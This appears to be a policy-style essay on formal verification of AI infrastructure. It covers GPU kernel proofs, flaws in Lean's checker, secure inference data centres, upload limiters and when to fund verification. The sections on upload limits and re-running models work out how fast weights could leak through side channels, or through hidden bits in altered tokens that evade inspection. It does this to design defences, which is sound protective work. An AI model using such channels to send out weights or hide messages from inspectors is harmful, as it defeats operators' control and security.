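In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds distinguishes difficult work from work that is merely expensive. He imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless they receive a verified version of the compiler GCC within a year. Dodds thinks enough money would make this possible, because CompCert has already shown how to verify a compiler. If the aliens ask for a verified web browser instead, money may not help, because nobody can say precisely what a browser should do.

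According to Dodds, a useful specification is mathematically simple, easy to reason about and accepted by both designers and users. It describes what happens at a clear boundary, and it changes little as the system evolves. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit this description, and they are the best-known successes of formal verification. Dodds suspects that they are a tiny and unrepresentative group. AI has since greatly reduced the work of writing proofs, but it has not given systems such as browsers a specification of this kind.

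AI systems contain both kinds of software. Matrix multiplication, softmax and all-reduce meet all of Dodds's conditions. It is much harder to specify how much rounding error to allow, how strictly to separate users, and what an outsider may learn from timing.

Koska, Koska and Koska (2026) ignore rounding in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* and treat all numbers as exact. They argue that a GPU kernel either computes the right function or does not, regardless of its use. But whether its rounding makes a model less accurate or makes training diverge depends on the use. A team can prove an error bound, but someone must first choose the bound by experimenting with the model, and a new number format may require new experiments.

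The obvious requirement for isolation is that one user's request never affects another's answer. Many servers violate it because the size of a batch can change the rounding. A weaker requirement could ignore rounding, but it would still have to specify what one user may learn about another. Prefix caching, which reuses work when two requests start with the same text, gives every user the correct result. But a request that hits the cache finishes sooner, so someone who guesses the start of another user's prompt might confirm the guess by timing the reply. Cheaper proofs do not make it easier for the company to choose between accepting this leak and giving each user a separate cache, which loses some of the savings.

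Timing leaks in hardware are harder still. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed out on a security mailing list that formal proofs did not protect anyone from Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors, because the chips behaved differently from people's models of them. The same concern applies to GPUs, since Avalos and Rogers, in *EoSS*, measured timing effects on parts of Nvidia's chips that programs written in PTX cannot reach. A proof based on a model of PTX alone would not cover these effects.

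### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a checker cannot detect a wrong model of the code, just as it cannot detect a wrong specification. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but their examples are convincing.

Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the part of the database etcd that keeps copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the general algorithm from the appendix of the paper that introduced it. The model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Formal models of this kind written by leading language models scored almost 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

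Another example starts from the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). An AI translator turned this into a Lean statement in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the Lean statement is provable even though the original is false. A theorem about a GPU kernel would be vacuous in the same way if it assumed a memory layout that no real launch could have. Koska and colleagues rule this out by also proving that each GPU kernel has at least one complete run under their assumptions.

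### Can AI write the specifications too?

AI can draft specifications cheaply, but it is harder to tell whether it can draft good ones. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes that existing ways of measuring this are limited.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave language models descriptions of programming problems together with C programs meant to solve them. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong, but the models were not told which. A wrong program should fail verification against a good specification, but the models sometimes wrote specifications too weak to expose the bug, or copied the bug into the specification. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem. An agent that has just written a GPU kernel is therefore a poor source for that kernel's specification.

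Andrews and Zhang (2026) got much better results in *Formalizing CPython* by testing what the AI wrote. They had Opus 5.5 copy functions from the Python interpreter CPython into Lean. The agents ran each copy against real Python on at least 50,000 difficult inputs, then proved a theorem about it. In the first attempt, fewer than half of the functions examined in a separate review passed. The proofs were valid but established very little. A theorem might show only that a function never returns a negative number, which is also true if the function always crashes.

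A second agent then checked whether a broken version of the function would also satisfy each theorem. In one file, the number of accepted functions rose from 0 to 135 out of 142 over five reviews. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the accepted work covered about 16% of CPython. Some valid proofs still did not hold for real Python. For example, one used a copy of the JSON encoder in which memory allocation always succeeds.

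This is good evidence that AI is lowering the cost of specifications as well as proofs. However, the method needs a reference to test against, as CPython is for Python and PyTorch can be for a GPU kernel. No existing program defines how much rounding error is acceptable or which leaks between users a company should tolerate. AI can suggest requirements and search for attacks, but people have to agree on the answers. How long that takes depends more on the company than on the tools. Once people agree, the answers should remain valid through many rewrites of the code.

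*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do for all programs. This applies to methods that must work for every text, so it does not make softmax hard to specify. An agent that finds an ambiguity can also ask its user.

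### What outsiders can find out about the chips

A proof about a GPU kernel depends on a model of the machine, and people outside Nvidia can base that model only on Nvidia's documents and experiments on its chips. Nvidia publishes a manual for PTX, which includes rules for what a thread may read after another thread writes. It has not documented SASS, the instructions its chips actually execute, and it rarely documents how its matrix units round.

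The PTX manual is enough for a small team to make real progress. Koska and colleagues, with help from several AI models, described 81 forms of instruction in 2,629 lines of Lean, which they reviewed themselves. Their model covers the H100's asynchronous copies and matrix multiplications, which LARK rejects. It treats an asynchronous copy as a set of separate reads and writes. Other work can rely on the copied data only after a thread has waited for the copy to finish. The model leaves the result of a matrix instruction unspecified until the program synchronizes correctly, so no proof can rely on the result before then.

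Where the manual is ambiguous, the model allows more outcomes. If a theorem holds for every outcome in the model, it also holds for the smaller set that a real chip can produce. But this makes some correct GPU kernels impossible to verify.

The model does not yet include the B200's matrix instructions, more than two and a half years after Nvidia announced that chip's generation. It also assumes that a GPU kernel never does anything the manual leaves undefined, because nobody outside Nvidia knows exactly what the compiler may do in such cases. A model of SASS would avoid the compiler, but it would have to define the computation for each class of instruction it uses. Avalos and Rogers extracted the instruction sets of seven generations from data inside Nvidia's tools, tested them on real chips, and found between 443 and 1,239 executable classes of instruction per generation.

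Proofs about rounding need a model of the arithmetic too, and the arithmetic changes between GPU generations. For example, when the V100's matrix unit adds 1, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴ in one step, it keeps 24 bits while adding, so it drops both small numbers and returns 1. The A100 keeps 25 bits and returns 1 + 2⁻²³, and the H100 keeps 26 bits.

Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out such rules for eleven Nvidia GPUs, from the V100 to the B200. They start with inputs designed to reveal particular features, build a software model, and compare it with the real chip on 10 million random inputs. When the results differ, an expert has to guess why and change the model. Khattak and Mikaitis call fully automating this process an open problem. Ten million inputs are also a tiny sample, since even multiplying two lists of sixteen 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible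 inputs.

Mistakes in models of a chip's arithmetic can go unnoticed. Earlier researchers had reported that AMD's MI100 keeps three extra bits when it adds 16-bit products. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, found that the MI100 adds them exactly. They could not study AMD's next generation because they had no access to the hardware.

Khattak and Mikaitis published their B200 model 21 months after Nvidia announced the chip's generation. Nvidia's generations have been about two years apart, so a proof that depended on this model would have covered the newest chip only briefly. A team that studied one chip instead of eleven could be faster, and many of the tests carry over to new chips. AI may well speed up the expert's part too. But Nvidia could save outsiders most of this work by publishing the rules, since it already has the design, and better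 AI does not guarantee that it will publish them.

### Can people trust the checker?

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Lean accepted it, but it was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's checker sometimes builds a helper definition while processing a data type, and that it never examined parameters that did not appear in the helper. An invalid expression in such a parameter could be used to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

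Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the bug. More worryingly, the false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug in an old version. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialized in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's checker, and that nanoda caught all of them. This suggests a second checker is worth running, as long as both are up to date.

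The trusted base also extends beyond the checker. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in how Lean splits up text that made a nonsensical proof of the theorem appear correct.

AI helped cause this damage, but it has also helped repair it. Claude wrote a new checker, con-leche, in Lean and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming a standard form of set theory is consistent. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he supervised the work. He began on July 30 with a different design but abandoned it because it was too slow. By October 15, 11 weeks after he began, con-leche came with Lean. A project to verify another checker, mostly by hand, had been under way for years. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

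Waiting a few months therefore did make this input cheaper. The bugs are a weak reason to postpone verifying AI software, since Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit one unless someone asked it to. Project size could become a bigger obstacle. De Moura warns that the current way of running independent checkers does not scale to projects of 50 million lines or more.

Maintaining trust in the checker also takes continuing work. When Lean's developers change its logic, Breitner has to adapt con-leche's proof. Updates can also break users' proofs. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that a new release of Lean broke 2 of the website's 26 proof files.

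### Someone has to read the theorem

A sound checker does not help if nobody reads the statement it has checked. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that for about 38 of these papers, the code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader could easily assume so.

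The Xena Project proposes four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code: whether the formal statement means what the text says, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only accepted axioms, and whether an independent checker accepts the proof. Computers can answer the last three. Answering the first can require a lot of reading. For example, the company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 28 hours to read them.

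Verifying GPU kernels requires relatively little human reading. The model by Koska and colleagues would take about 13 hours to read at the same pace, compared with 130 hours for the 26,000-line trusted part of the libsignal proof. Nobody has to reread the model when the GPU kernel changes. The specification of each operation is also short, and nobody has to read the 34,000 lines of proof. AI can help a reader find weak statements, as it did for CPython, but people still have to decide what they want to prove.

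Keles adds that the old safeguards no longer work. When a proof took years, other experts examined it closely and its authors had reputations to protect. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. He wants every claim of formal verification to list the exact properties proved and the proof's assumptions.

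The engineers who own the code also have to want the proof, and verification creates work for them. The CPython project alone produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways that ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how Runtime Verification found a defect in Linux and then joined the work on fixing it, which is probably a better way to win over maintainers than sending them a report.

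The best evidence on adoption comes from Amazon's four-year replacement of its authorization engine. AI could now write much of the compiler that turned the verified code into readable Java. It is less clear that AI could shorten the comparison with live traffic, or the time engineers need before they trust a check that can block their release. A company has to go through that process at least once, whenever it starts. The habits its engineers form should then last through code changes better than any single proof, because they don't depend on a particular GPU kernel or chip.

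## Can part of the system be held still so that it can be verified?

The estimates above treat the pace of change as given, but a company chooses much of it. It can postpone an update or decline to use a faster GPU kernel. It can also design a system so that the parts most worth verifying rarely need to change.

### A data centre with fixed software

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, proposes holding almost an entire facility still. It describes purpose-built data centres that would run trained models and protect them against the most capable state attackers. Operators would keep the software fixed, allow few outside connections and restrict physical access. Engineers would build in only the features needed for this purpose and reserve formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance, including the protocols that carry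 data between partitions.

A partition is a group of machines or programs that can exchange data with the rest only through controlled links. Within one machine, a verified kernel such as seL4 could enforce the separation. Between machines, RAND's design uses data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a simple version for optical fibre. The sending side has a laser but no light detector, the receiving side has a detector but no laser, and an optical isolator between them blocks light going the wrong way. A software fault therefore cannot make the link carry data in reverse.

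A data centre that answers questions still needs a link out, and a diode does not limit what leaves through that link. A verified protocol could limit this by rejecting any message that lacks the agreed format and size.

Several guarantees then no longer depend on the model, so they hold whether it uses grouped-query or sparse attention, and even if its GPU kernels are faulty. Data cannot flow backwards through a diode, one partition cannot read another's memory, and only permitted messages cross the boundary. Whether the model's answers are correct still depends on its architecture.

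Keeping the software unchanged would also prevent operators from quickly repairing bugs in the unverified parts, so the design relies on partitions and a small number of connections to keep attackers away from those parts. RAND thinks such a data centre could be built with existing technology, but it recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so there is no operating record to judge it by.

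### Thin layers that ignore the model

A company can apply the same idea without freezing a whole data centre, by putting the property it cares about into a small component that handles only bytes, encrypted files or requests.

| Layer | What it handles | What a proof could guarantee | What would require new proof work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload limiter | Packets and their sizes | No more than a set amount of data leaves each day | A new packet format or network chip |
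| Key service | Encrypted weights and software fingerprints | Only approved software receives the key | A new fingerprint format |
| Authorization engine | Requests and policies | Every decision follows the policies | A new policy language |
| Network tap | Raw traffic | Only fingerprints of the traffic leave the tap | A new packet format or fingerprint method |

The upload limiter shows how few details such a proof needs. Let B be the number of bytes allowed per day and c the number sent so far that day. The limiter forwards a packet of s bytes only if c + s ≤ B, and then adds s to c. Each day starts with c = 0, forwarding a packet keeps c ≤ B, and nothing else increases c, so the limit always holds. A real limiter must also handle packets that arrive at the same moment, and someone must make sure that no cable bypasses it. The proof and these two requirements stay the same when the company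 replaces its model.

How much protection the limit gives depends on the service. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, calculates that a hidden leak of 5,000 bits a second would take over three years to extract the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. For DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, it would take 34 years. An upload limit at that rate would still allow about 22,000 replies a day, assuming 600 tokens per reply and about four bytes per token.

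A large public service sends far more. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many developers' models. OpenRouter handled about two trillion tokens a day, and replies made up about a tenth of the tokens in an average exchange. That is about 800 GB of outgoing text a day, more than the 671 GB that DeepSeek-V3's weights occupy at 8 bits. A limit on outgoing data high enough for that traffic would also let a complete copy of the weights leave every day.

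A low limit also does not protect small secrets. A 100 KB description of a new training method would get out in under three minutes at 5,000 bits a second. RAND has a separate framework for protecting algorithmic insights that lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain them.

The key service protects weights differently. The company stores them encrypted, and the server starts in a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. The hardware then signs a fingerprint of the software running there, a step called attestation. According to Nvidia, the server receives the decryption key only after the fingerprint passes a check. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, users can also use this check to confirm which software will process their data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise treat keeping the model and users' data confidential as two parts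 of one problem.

The model stays an encrypted file until the serving software receives the key, so a new architecture doesn't change the key service. New serving software has a new fingerprint, though, and someone has to approve it. A proof could establish that unapproved software never gets the key, but approved software might still leak the weights after decrypting them. The hardware that signs the fingerprint also has to be trusted.

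Cankaya's network taps are simpler still. They would use fixed circuits to record fingerprints of all traffic, without running software or interpreting the content. The case for this simplicity comes partly from nuclear arms control, where researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with very minimal chips. Cankaya knows of no commercial tap of this kind.

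The same working paper cites TrustGuard, a small device that rechecks an untrusted processor's arithmetic before releasing any output. Its prototype has 3,543 lines of hardware description, less than half the length of seL4's original C code. Its checks depend on the processor's instruction set rather than on the program it runs.

### Re-running the model to check a claim

A fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a record since the tap captured it, but not that the recorded answer came from the declared model. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to check which model produced the answer under an agreement between rival states. They would choose past requests at random, run the declared model on the same inputs and compare the results with the records. If an operator misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however many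 records there are.

Parts of this scheme depend on the architecture no more than the taps do. A small trusted device can compare two results bit by bit, while a fast, untrusted machine does the calculation without access to the expected answer. The calculation itself depends more on the architecture, because the two results must agree exactly.

A looser match would leave room for hidden messages. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which a second run reproduced over 98% of tokens. If a naive inspector accepted any reply with up to 2% of its tokens changed, an operator could alter 12 tokens in a 600-token reply, and the choice of which 12 could carry about 80 bits. At OpenRouter's volume, that is about 3 GB a day, enough to smuggle out DeepSeek-V3's weights in some 200 days. Better statistical checks would reduce this leak but not eliminate it. *EigenAI* (2026), which presents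 a system for settling disputes about AI outputs, also requires exact equality, because a single stray bit would make an honest disagreement look dishonest.

Exact equality depends on nearly everything that churn affects. Cankaya lists the chip model, the weights, how the model is split across chips, the software versions, any custom GPU kernels, and the number of requests in each batch. *BlockLock* (2026) claims identical bits only for a fixed deployment, which it defines to include the hardware and software.

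Only some software updates change a model's results. On A100 chips, Cankaya found identical results under versions 12.8 and 12.9 of Nvidia's CUDA software. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1, however, the model's internal values shifted by 1–5% because Nvidia's matrix library had changed how it selects GPU kernels. An inspector cannot know in advance whether the next update will cause such a shift.

The operator can still update its software, provided the inspectors can reproduce every version it used for as long as they may want to check the records. They could keep the old software and chips, or emulate them. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and matched the attention block of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, in all 71 million intermediate values compared. It had to copy the order of additions in each GPU kernel, the rounding inside the matrix units and the way the compiler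 merges certain operations. The emulator covers version 2 of FlashAttention, so a model with a new attention mechanism would require new work on the emulator but not on the taps.

Reproducibility can also slow the servers. GPU kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size reduce throughput by about 20% according to Cankaya, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 61.5% for the same developers' baseline version. The two figures probably measure different things, and DeepSeek reports only minimal overhead for its own versions. Cankaya avoids the slowdown by recording the batch size instead. Training is harder to reproduce because some GPU kernels for computing gradients add numbers in whatever order the threads finish.

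A memory error can cause a mismatch even when the records are perfect and no one has cheated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites estimates of one to thirty memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. Across 100,000 devices, that is one error every two weeks to fourteen months. Repeating the calculation would usually show whether a memory error was the cause. A match does not prove that the result is correct, since rerunning faulty software reproduces the fault.

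### What does standing still cost?

A frozen system doesn't benefit from later improvements in speed. Nvidia sped up the training of a GPT-3-sized model by 27% between June 2023 and June 2024 through software alone, using the same 512 H100 chips. Browne and colleagues cite this as an example of performance that goes unused until software catches up with the hardware.

If software improves by a factor G each year and a company updates it only every T years, the average share of possible output that it loses is

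1 − (1 − G^(−T)) / (T ln G)

The table gives this loss for the 27% gain and for a much larger one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

| Time between updates | Average loss at 27% a year | Average loss at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 34% |
| 1 year | 11% | 53% |
| 2 years | 21% | 73% |

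The last column overstates the loss from freezing serving software. Algorithmic efficiency concerns the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Much of the improvement comes from better data and training methods, and it reaches users through new weights. Frozen serving software can load new weights if the architecture stays the same, as it did for about a year in Moonshot's Kimi models. The loss is much greater when the better model needs new layers. Software frozen for DeepSeek-V3 could not run V4. Since developers keep an attention design for only about a year, a two-year freeze would probably exclude some of the best models.

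The 27% has the opposite weakness, because it describes training on a chip already in wide use, and newer chips have gained faster. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports that training throughput per GB300 chip rose by about half in seven months. For serving DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia reports up to 2.8 times the throughput per Blackwell chip after three months of software work, and elsewhere up to five times better performance in four months when users need fast replies. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Says Blackwell Software Optimizations Cut DeepSeek V4 Token Costs* reports that costs fell by up to a factor of five in about a month. These are best cases from the company that sells the chips, but anyone who froze V4's serving software at the start of that month might have paid several times too much per token.

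Such gains slow down. According to Nvidia's *Peak Training*, the performance of the H100's generation on the GPT-3 benchmark had improved by about 30% between its introduction and late 2024, little more than the 27% it had gained by June. A company that wants to freeze its software should therefore wait until the first burst of optimization on a new chip or model ends.

A frontier developer should not freeze its GPU kernels merely to save proof work. If kernels improve by 27% a year, updating once a year instead of twice raises the average loss of speed from about 6% to 11%. If the team has to redo the 20 person-year proof from the earlier example at every change, skipping one change saves $10 million at $500,000 per person-year. The extra loss of speed outweighs that saving once the company spends more than about $190 million a year on the affected chips. If a repair takes only 5% of the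 original effort, the threshold falls to about $9 million. A frontier developer spends far more than either amount on computing.

### Who would accept the loss?

RAND recommends its data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that fixed software and limited connectivity make them unsuitable for general use. These users may send few enough requests for a strict upload limit to work. They may also value secrecy and dependable service more than an extra 10% or 20% of speed.

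States that sign an agreement might accept some loss if their rivals bear it too. Cankaya expects monitoring equipment to be politically and commercially acceptable only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. By that standard, the 11% average loss from yearly updates would be too much even before counting the price of the equipment. A large loss or expense would also give each side a reason to move work to unmonitored chips.

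If a commercial developer runs the same model in a secure data centre and on ordinary public servers, a thief can take the weights from the public servers. Protecting the weights requires controls wherever a copy exists, including the training cluster, where fixed software is least practical. Upload limiters and key services do none of the model's arithmetic, so the developer could keep them fixed on all these machines and still install faster GPU kernels every week.

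## Should the money be spent now or later?

A company could verify an upload limiter or a key service today and probably keep using the proof for years. For GPU kernels, serving software and training plans, the same budget may buy far more verification in two years. Developers, charities and governments have to decide when to spend despite this uncertainty, and their advisers disagree.

### The case for waiting

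Hickey and a few AI agents built a verified compiler and a processor design in a week, as part of a mission that dates from 1992. By Hickey's account, the mission had been on hold for fifteen years until AI arrived. Hickey compares the result with systems such as seL4 and CompCert, which took expert teams years to build. Funding the project in 2011 would have meant paying for years of that kind of labour.

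A shorter wait might have the same benefit. AI companies will keep improving their models whether or not anyone funds verification, so proofs will get cheaper at no expense to the funder. Some of today's code will also have been replaced by then, and a funder who waited can spend the money on verifying whatever replaced it.

Waiting also leaves more money for testing. Engineers can fix a bug the same week a fuzzer finds it, whereas a proof guarantees nothing until it is finished. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter about British research funding, Anthropic's models have reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities, including one in Linux that had gone unnoticed since 2003. Even Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, titled a December 2025 post "Test, don't (just) verify".

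### Accidents and attackers

Testing works better against accidents than against attackers. Suppose a component has 20 faults and testing has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the faults do harm at random, testing removes about 90% of the harm. But an attacker needs only one fault, and the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

Attackers can also use AI to search for bugs. When Anthropic announced its proofs about 123 libraries, it wrote that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, and that the standard defences are no longer sufficient. A proof would rule out every fault of the kind it covers, if its assumptions hold.

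The threat of attack is a good reason to verify now the few components that every attack has to pass through, but a much weaker reason to start on everything at once. People who prefer to wait can reply that an attacker will go around a verified component. If a system has ten components, each with a 20% chance of containing an exploitable fault, the chance that at least one does is 89%, and verifying one of them lowers this only to 87%. This reply doesn't apply to a component that attackers can't avoid. If all outgoing data goes through one upload limiter, for example, faults elsewhere do not help a thief send out more than the limit allows.

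### The case for starting now

Some losses during the wait would be permanent, since a company cannot recall a stolen copy of its weights. If it wastes money on a proof, it can still write another one later.

How much the wait matters also depends on how quickly the owner can patch the software. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a blog post, describes systems that have to run without interruption. Their owners may find continuous exploitation more tolerable in the short term than stopping to install a patch. An AI company can update its servers much more easily, so it has less need for a proof that its software is free of faults that only degrade answers.

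Another reason to start early is that some of the work takes a long time however cheap proofs become. Amazon, for example, spent four years on its authorization engine, mostly on tasks other than writing the code and proofs. Hickey's agents designed a chip in days, but the manufacturer will need about nine months to deliver it. RAND advises starting on detailed designs and prototypes of secure data centres, and a proof about such a data centre is of no use until it is built.

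Early work can also influence designs before they settle. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified, and he considers the hardware that runs AI an important part of this. Engineers can choose to write programs that are easy to verify, so they can do this despite the common objection that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Amazon, for example, wrote a new authorization engine instead of verifying its old Java code. Chip designers have to make this choice before manufacture, because a chip can't be rewired afterwards.

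The last argument for starting early is that tools and skills accumulate. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois expects better benchmarks to produce better tools, which make the next system easier to secure. Galois earns money from such work, so it would benefit from an early start. The seL4 project supports its argument, since almost half of the effort on the proof went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. But those tools were built for people to use, whereas a tool that makes up for the weaknesses of a 2026 language model may be useless by 2028.

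### Ord on the timing of labour

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord examines the same choice for a much larger problem, the risks that threaten humanity's survival. Work against these risks may take decades, and Ord considers five effects that make labour more valuable at some times than at others.

Nearsightedness is a reason to spend later. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, so early work may go in the wrong direction. This would have happened to a team that chose to verify the residual connection in 2024, but not to one that specified all-reduce, because people already knew exactly what all-reduce should do.

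Course setting is best done early, because the choice of direction affects all later work and becomes harder to reverse. The teams that verify GPU kernels and training plans use, between them, at least four separate sets of definitions for PyTorch's operations. Agreeing on one set now would mean converting a few hundred proofs at most. If AI agents produce proofs by the thousand, switching to one set in two years will take much more work.

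Self-improvement, which means making oneself or one's tools more productive, also favours early work. Suppose a tool takes 0.7 person-years to build and saves a tenth of a team's later labour. It is worth building if the team has ten person-years of work ahead, because it saves one person-year, but not if only five are left, because it then saves only half a person-year. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the tool will keep its value when AI is improving so quickly.

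An early start helps growth, the work of attracting more people and money, because new people can recruit others. If everyone in a field trained one more person each year, the field would be eight times as large after three years. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes an international fellowship that would quickly train many computer scientists to protect critical infrastructure with AI-enabled formal methods. Fellows would build and apply new tools, then take their expertise home. Training people to write proofs by hand would be a poor investment now, but the field still needs people who can judge whether a specification is right.

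Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done one after another. Adding people can't shorten such a sequence much, so the work has to start early. A verification team needs a specification before it can write the proof, and it may have to correct the specification after comparing it with live traffic. Engineers then need time to trust the result.

Ord concluded that the following decade should include more work on course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more direct work on particular risks later. That decade is now over, and his schedule covered decades, whereas the choice here is between this year and the next two or three. The five effects are therefore more useful here than the dates.

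Ord's argument is about labour, which nobody can store. An expert who does something else this year cannot work twice as many hours next year. But a funder can save money, paying for the early work now and keeping the rest of the budget for proofs.

### When nobody knows the deadline

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015) adds uncertainty about when a risk will arrive. Cotton-Barratt mainly argues that, other things being equal, people should prioritize earlier work and risks that might come soon, because of this uncertainty, because extra work brings diminishing returns, and because more people will probably work on the problem later.

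A small example shows how these reasons combine. Suppose a serious attack on an AI company is equally likely at the end of year 1, 2 or 3. The company has ten people working on protection, and AI doubles their productivity every year. If one unit is the work one person does in year 1, they will have done 10, 30 or 70 units by the time of the attack. Let the value of W units be ln W, so one more unit adds about 1/W.

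| When the company adds one person-year | Units added | Attacks it helps against | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | All three dates | ⅓(1/10 + 1/30 + 1/70) = 0.049 |
| Year 2 | 2 | The last two dates | ⅔(1/30 + 1/70) = 0.032 |
| Year 3 | 4 | Only the last date | 4/3 × 1/70 = 0.019 |

The person-year in year 1 is worth about two and a half times as much as the one in year 3, even though AI makes the later one four times as productive. The earlier one helps whenever the attack comes, and it makes a larger difference in an early attack because the company has done so little by then.

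This depends on diminishing returns, which are a fair assumption for a list of separate tasks, such as specifying ten interfaces in order of importance, because the first few tasks bring most of the benefit. But a single large proof brings most of its value at the end. If a proof needs 72 units of work and the team will have done 70 by the last date, one more person-year in year 3 brings the total to 74 and finishes the proof, while one more in year 1 brings it only to 71. Uncertainty about the date is therefore a reason to start early on small, separately useful pieces, but not on a proof that will take years.

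In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for how people combine their efforts. Although one company may have to bet on a single date, several funders can prepare for different dates, with one paying for protection that would be ready within months and another for tools that will take years.

### How ARIA changed its plan

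ARIA, the British research agency that funds Keystone, has already had to revise an early investment. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027, originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks an AI's output against agreed safety limits before anyone acts on it.

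By May 2026, AI had improved faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning models into tools for verification, as the programme's director explains in *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026). ARIA probably did this because general-purpose models had become good enough to need less special training. The director also writes that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

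Both sides can cite this case. Within about two years, progress in AI had overtaken a sizeable part of the plan, as people who prefer to wait would predict. But ARIA had only earmarked the £18 million, so it could still spend the money on something else. It also tried to deliver the tools faster rather than wait for better AI.

Several of these tools could reduce the cost of keeping proofs up to date. Ammann wants a database that accepts a new fact only with a valid proof and adds it without rechecking everything else. If two agents make conflicting changes, it should identify the requirement they violate, whereas ordinary version control shows only which lines of text differ. Many agents should be able to explore proofs in parallel without waiting for one another. The programme also aims for proofs that survive real-world changes to maintained codebases.

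As part of the programme, ARIA also wants to develop a common mathematical language for describing systems as different as software, power grids and clinical trials. For AI infrastructure, this is a riskier investment than the database. Power grids may need such a language, but the large proofs about Signal's code and the 123 libraries needed only Lean or Rocq.

ARIA has funded tools first and most applications later, whether or not it originally planned to. By May 2026, it had committed all its money for tools but still had some left for applications. That year it opened a £20 million call for AI-enabled formal methods in cybersecurity. According to Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the teams must build production-quality, security-critical components and prove their key properties. According to the call, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", since a checker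 verifies the proofs. Donaldson considers work on the software that serves AI models urgent because businesses, governments and the public now depend on it every day.

### What experts and other funders want

In one of the few expert judgements on the subject, Gekker and colleagues rank formal verification ninth in importance. One reason they give is that few software engineers could use verification tools in the past, but AI coding agents may allow people to verify components for which this was previously infeasible. A high rank for importance does not by itself mean that the work should happen this year, because the same advances will make it easier next year.

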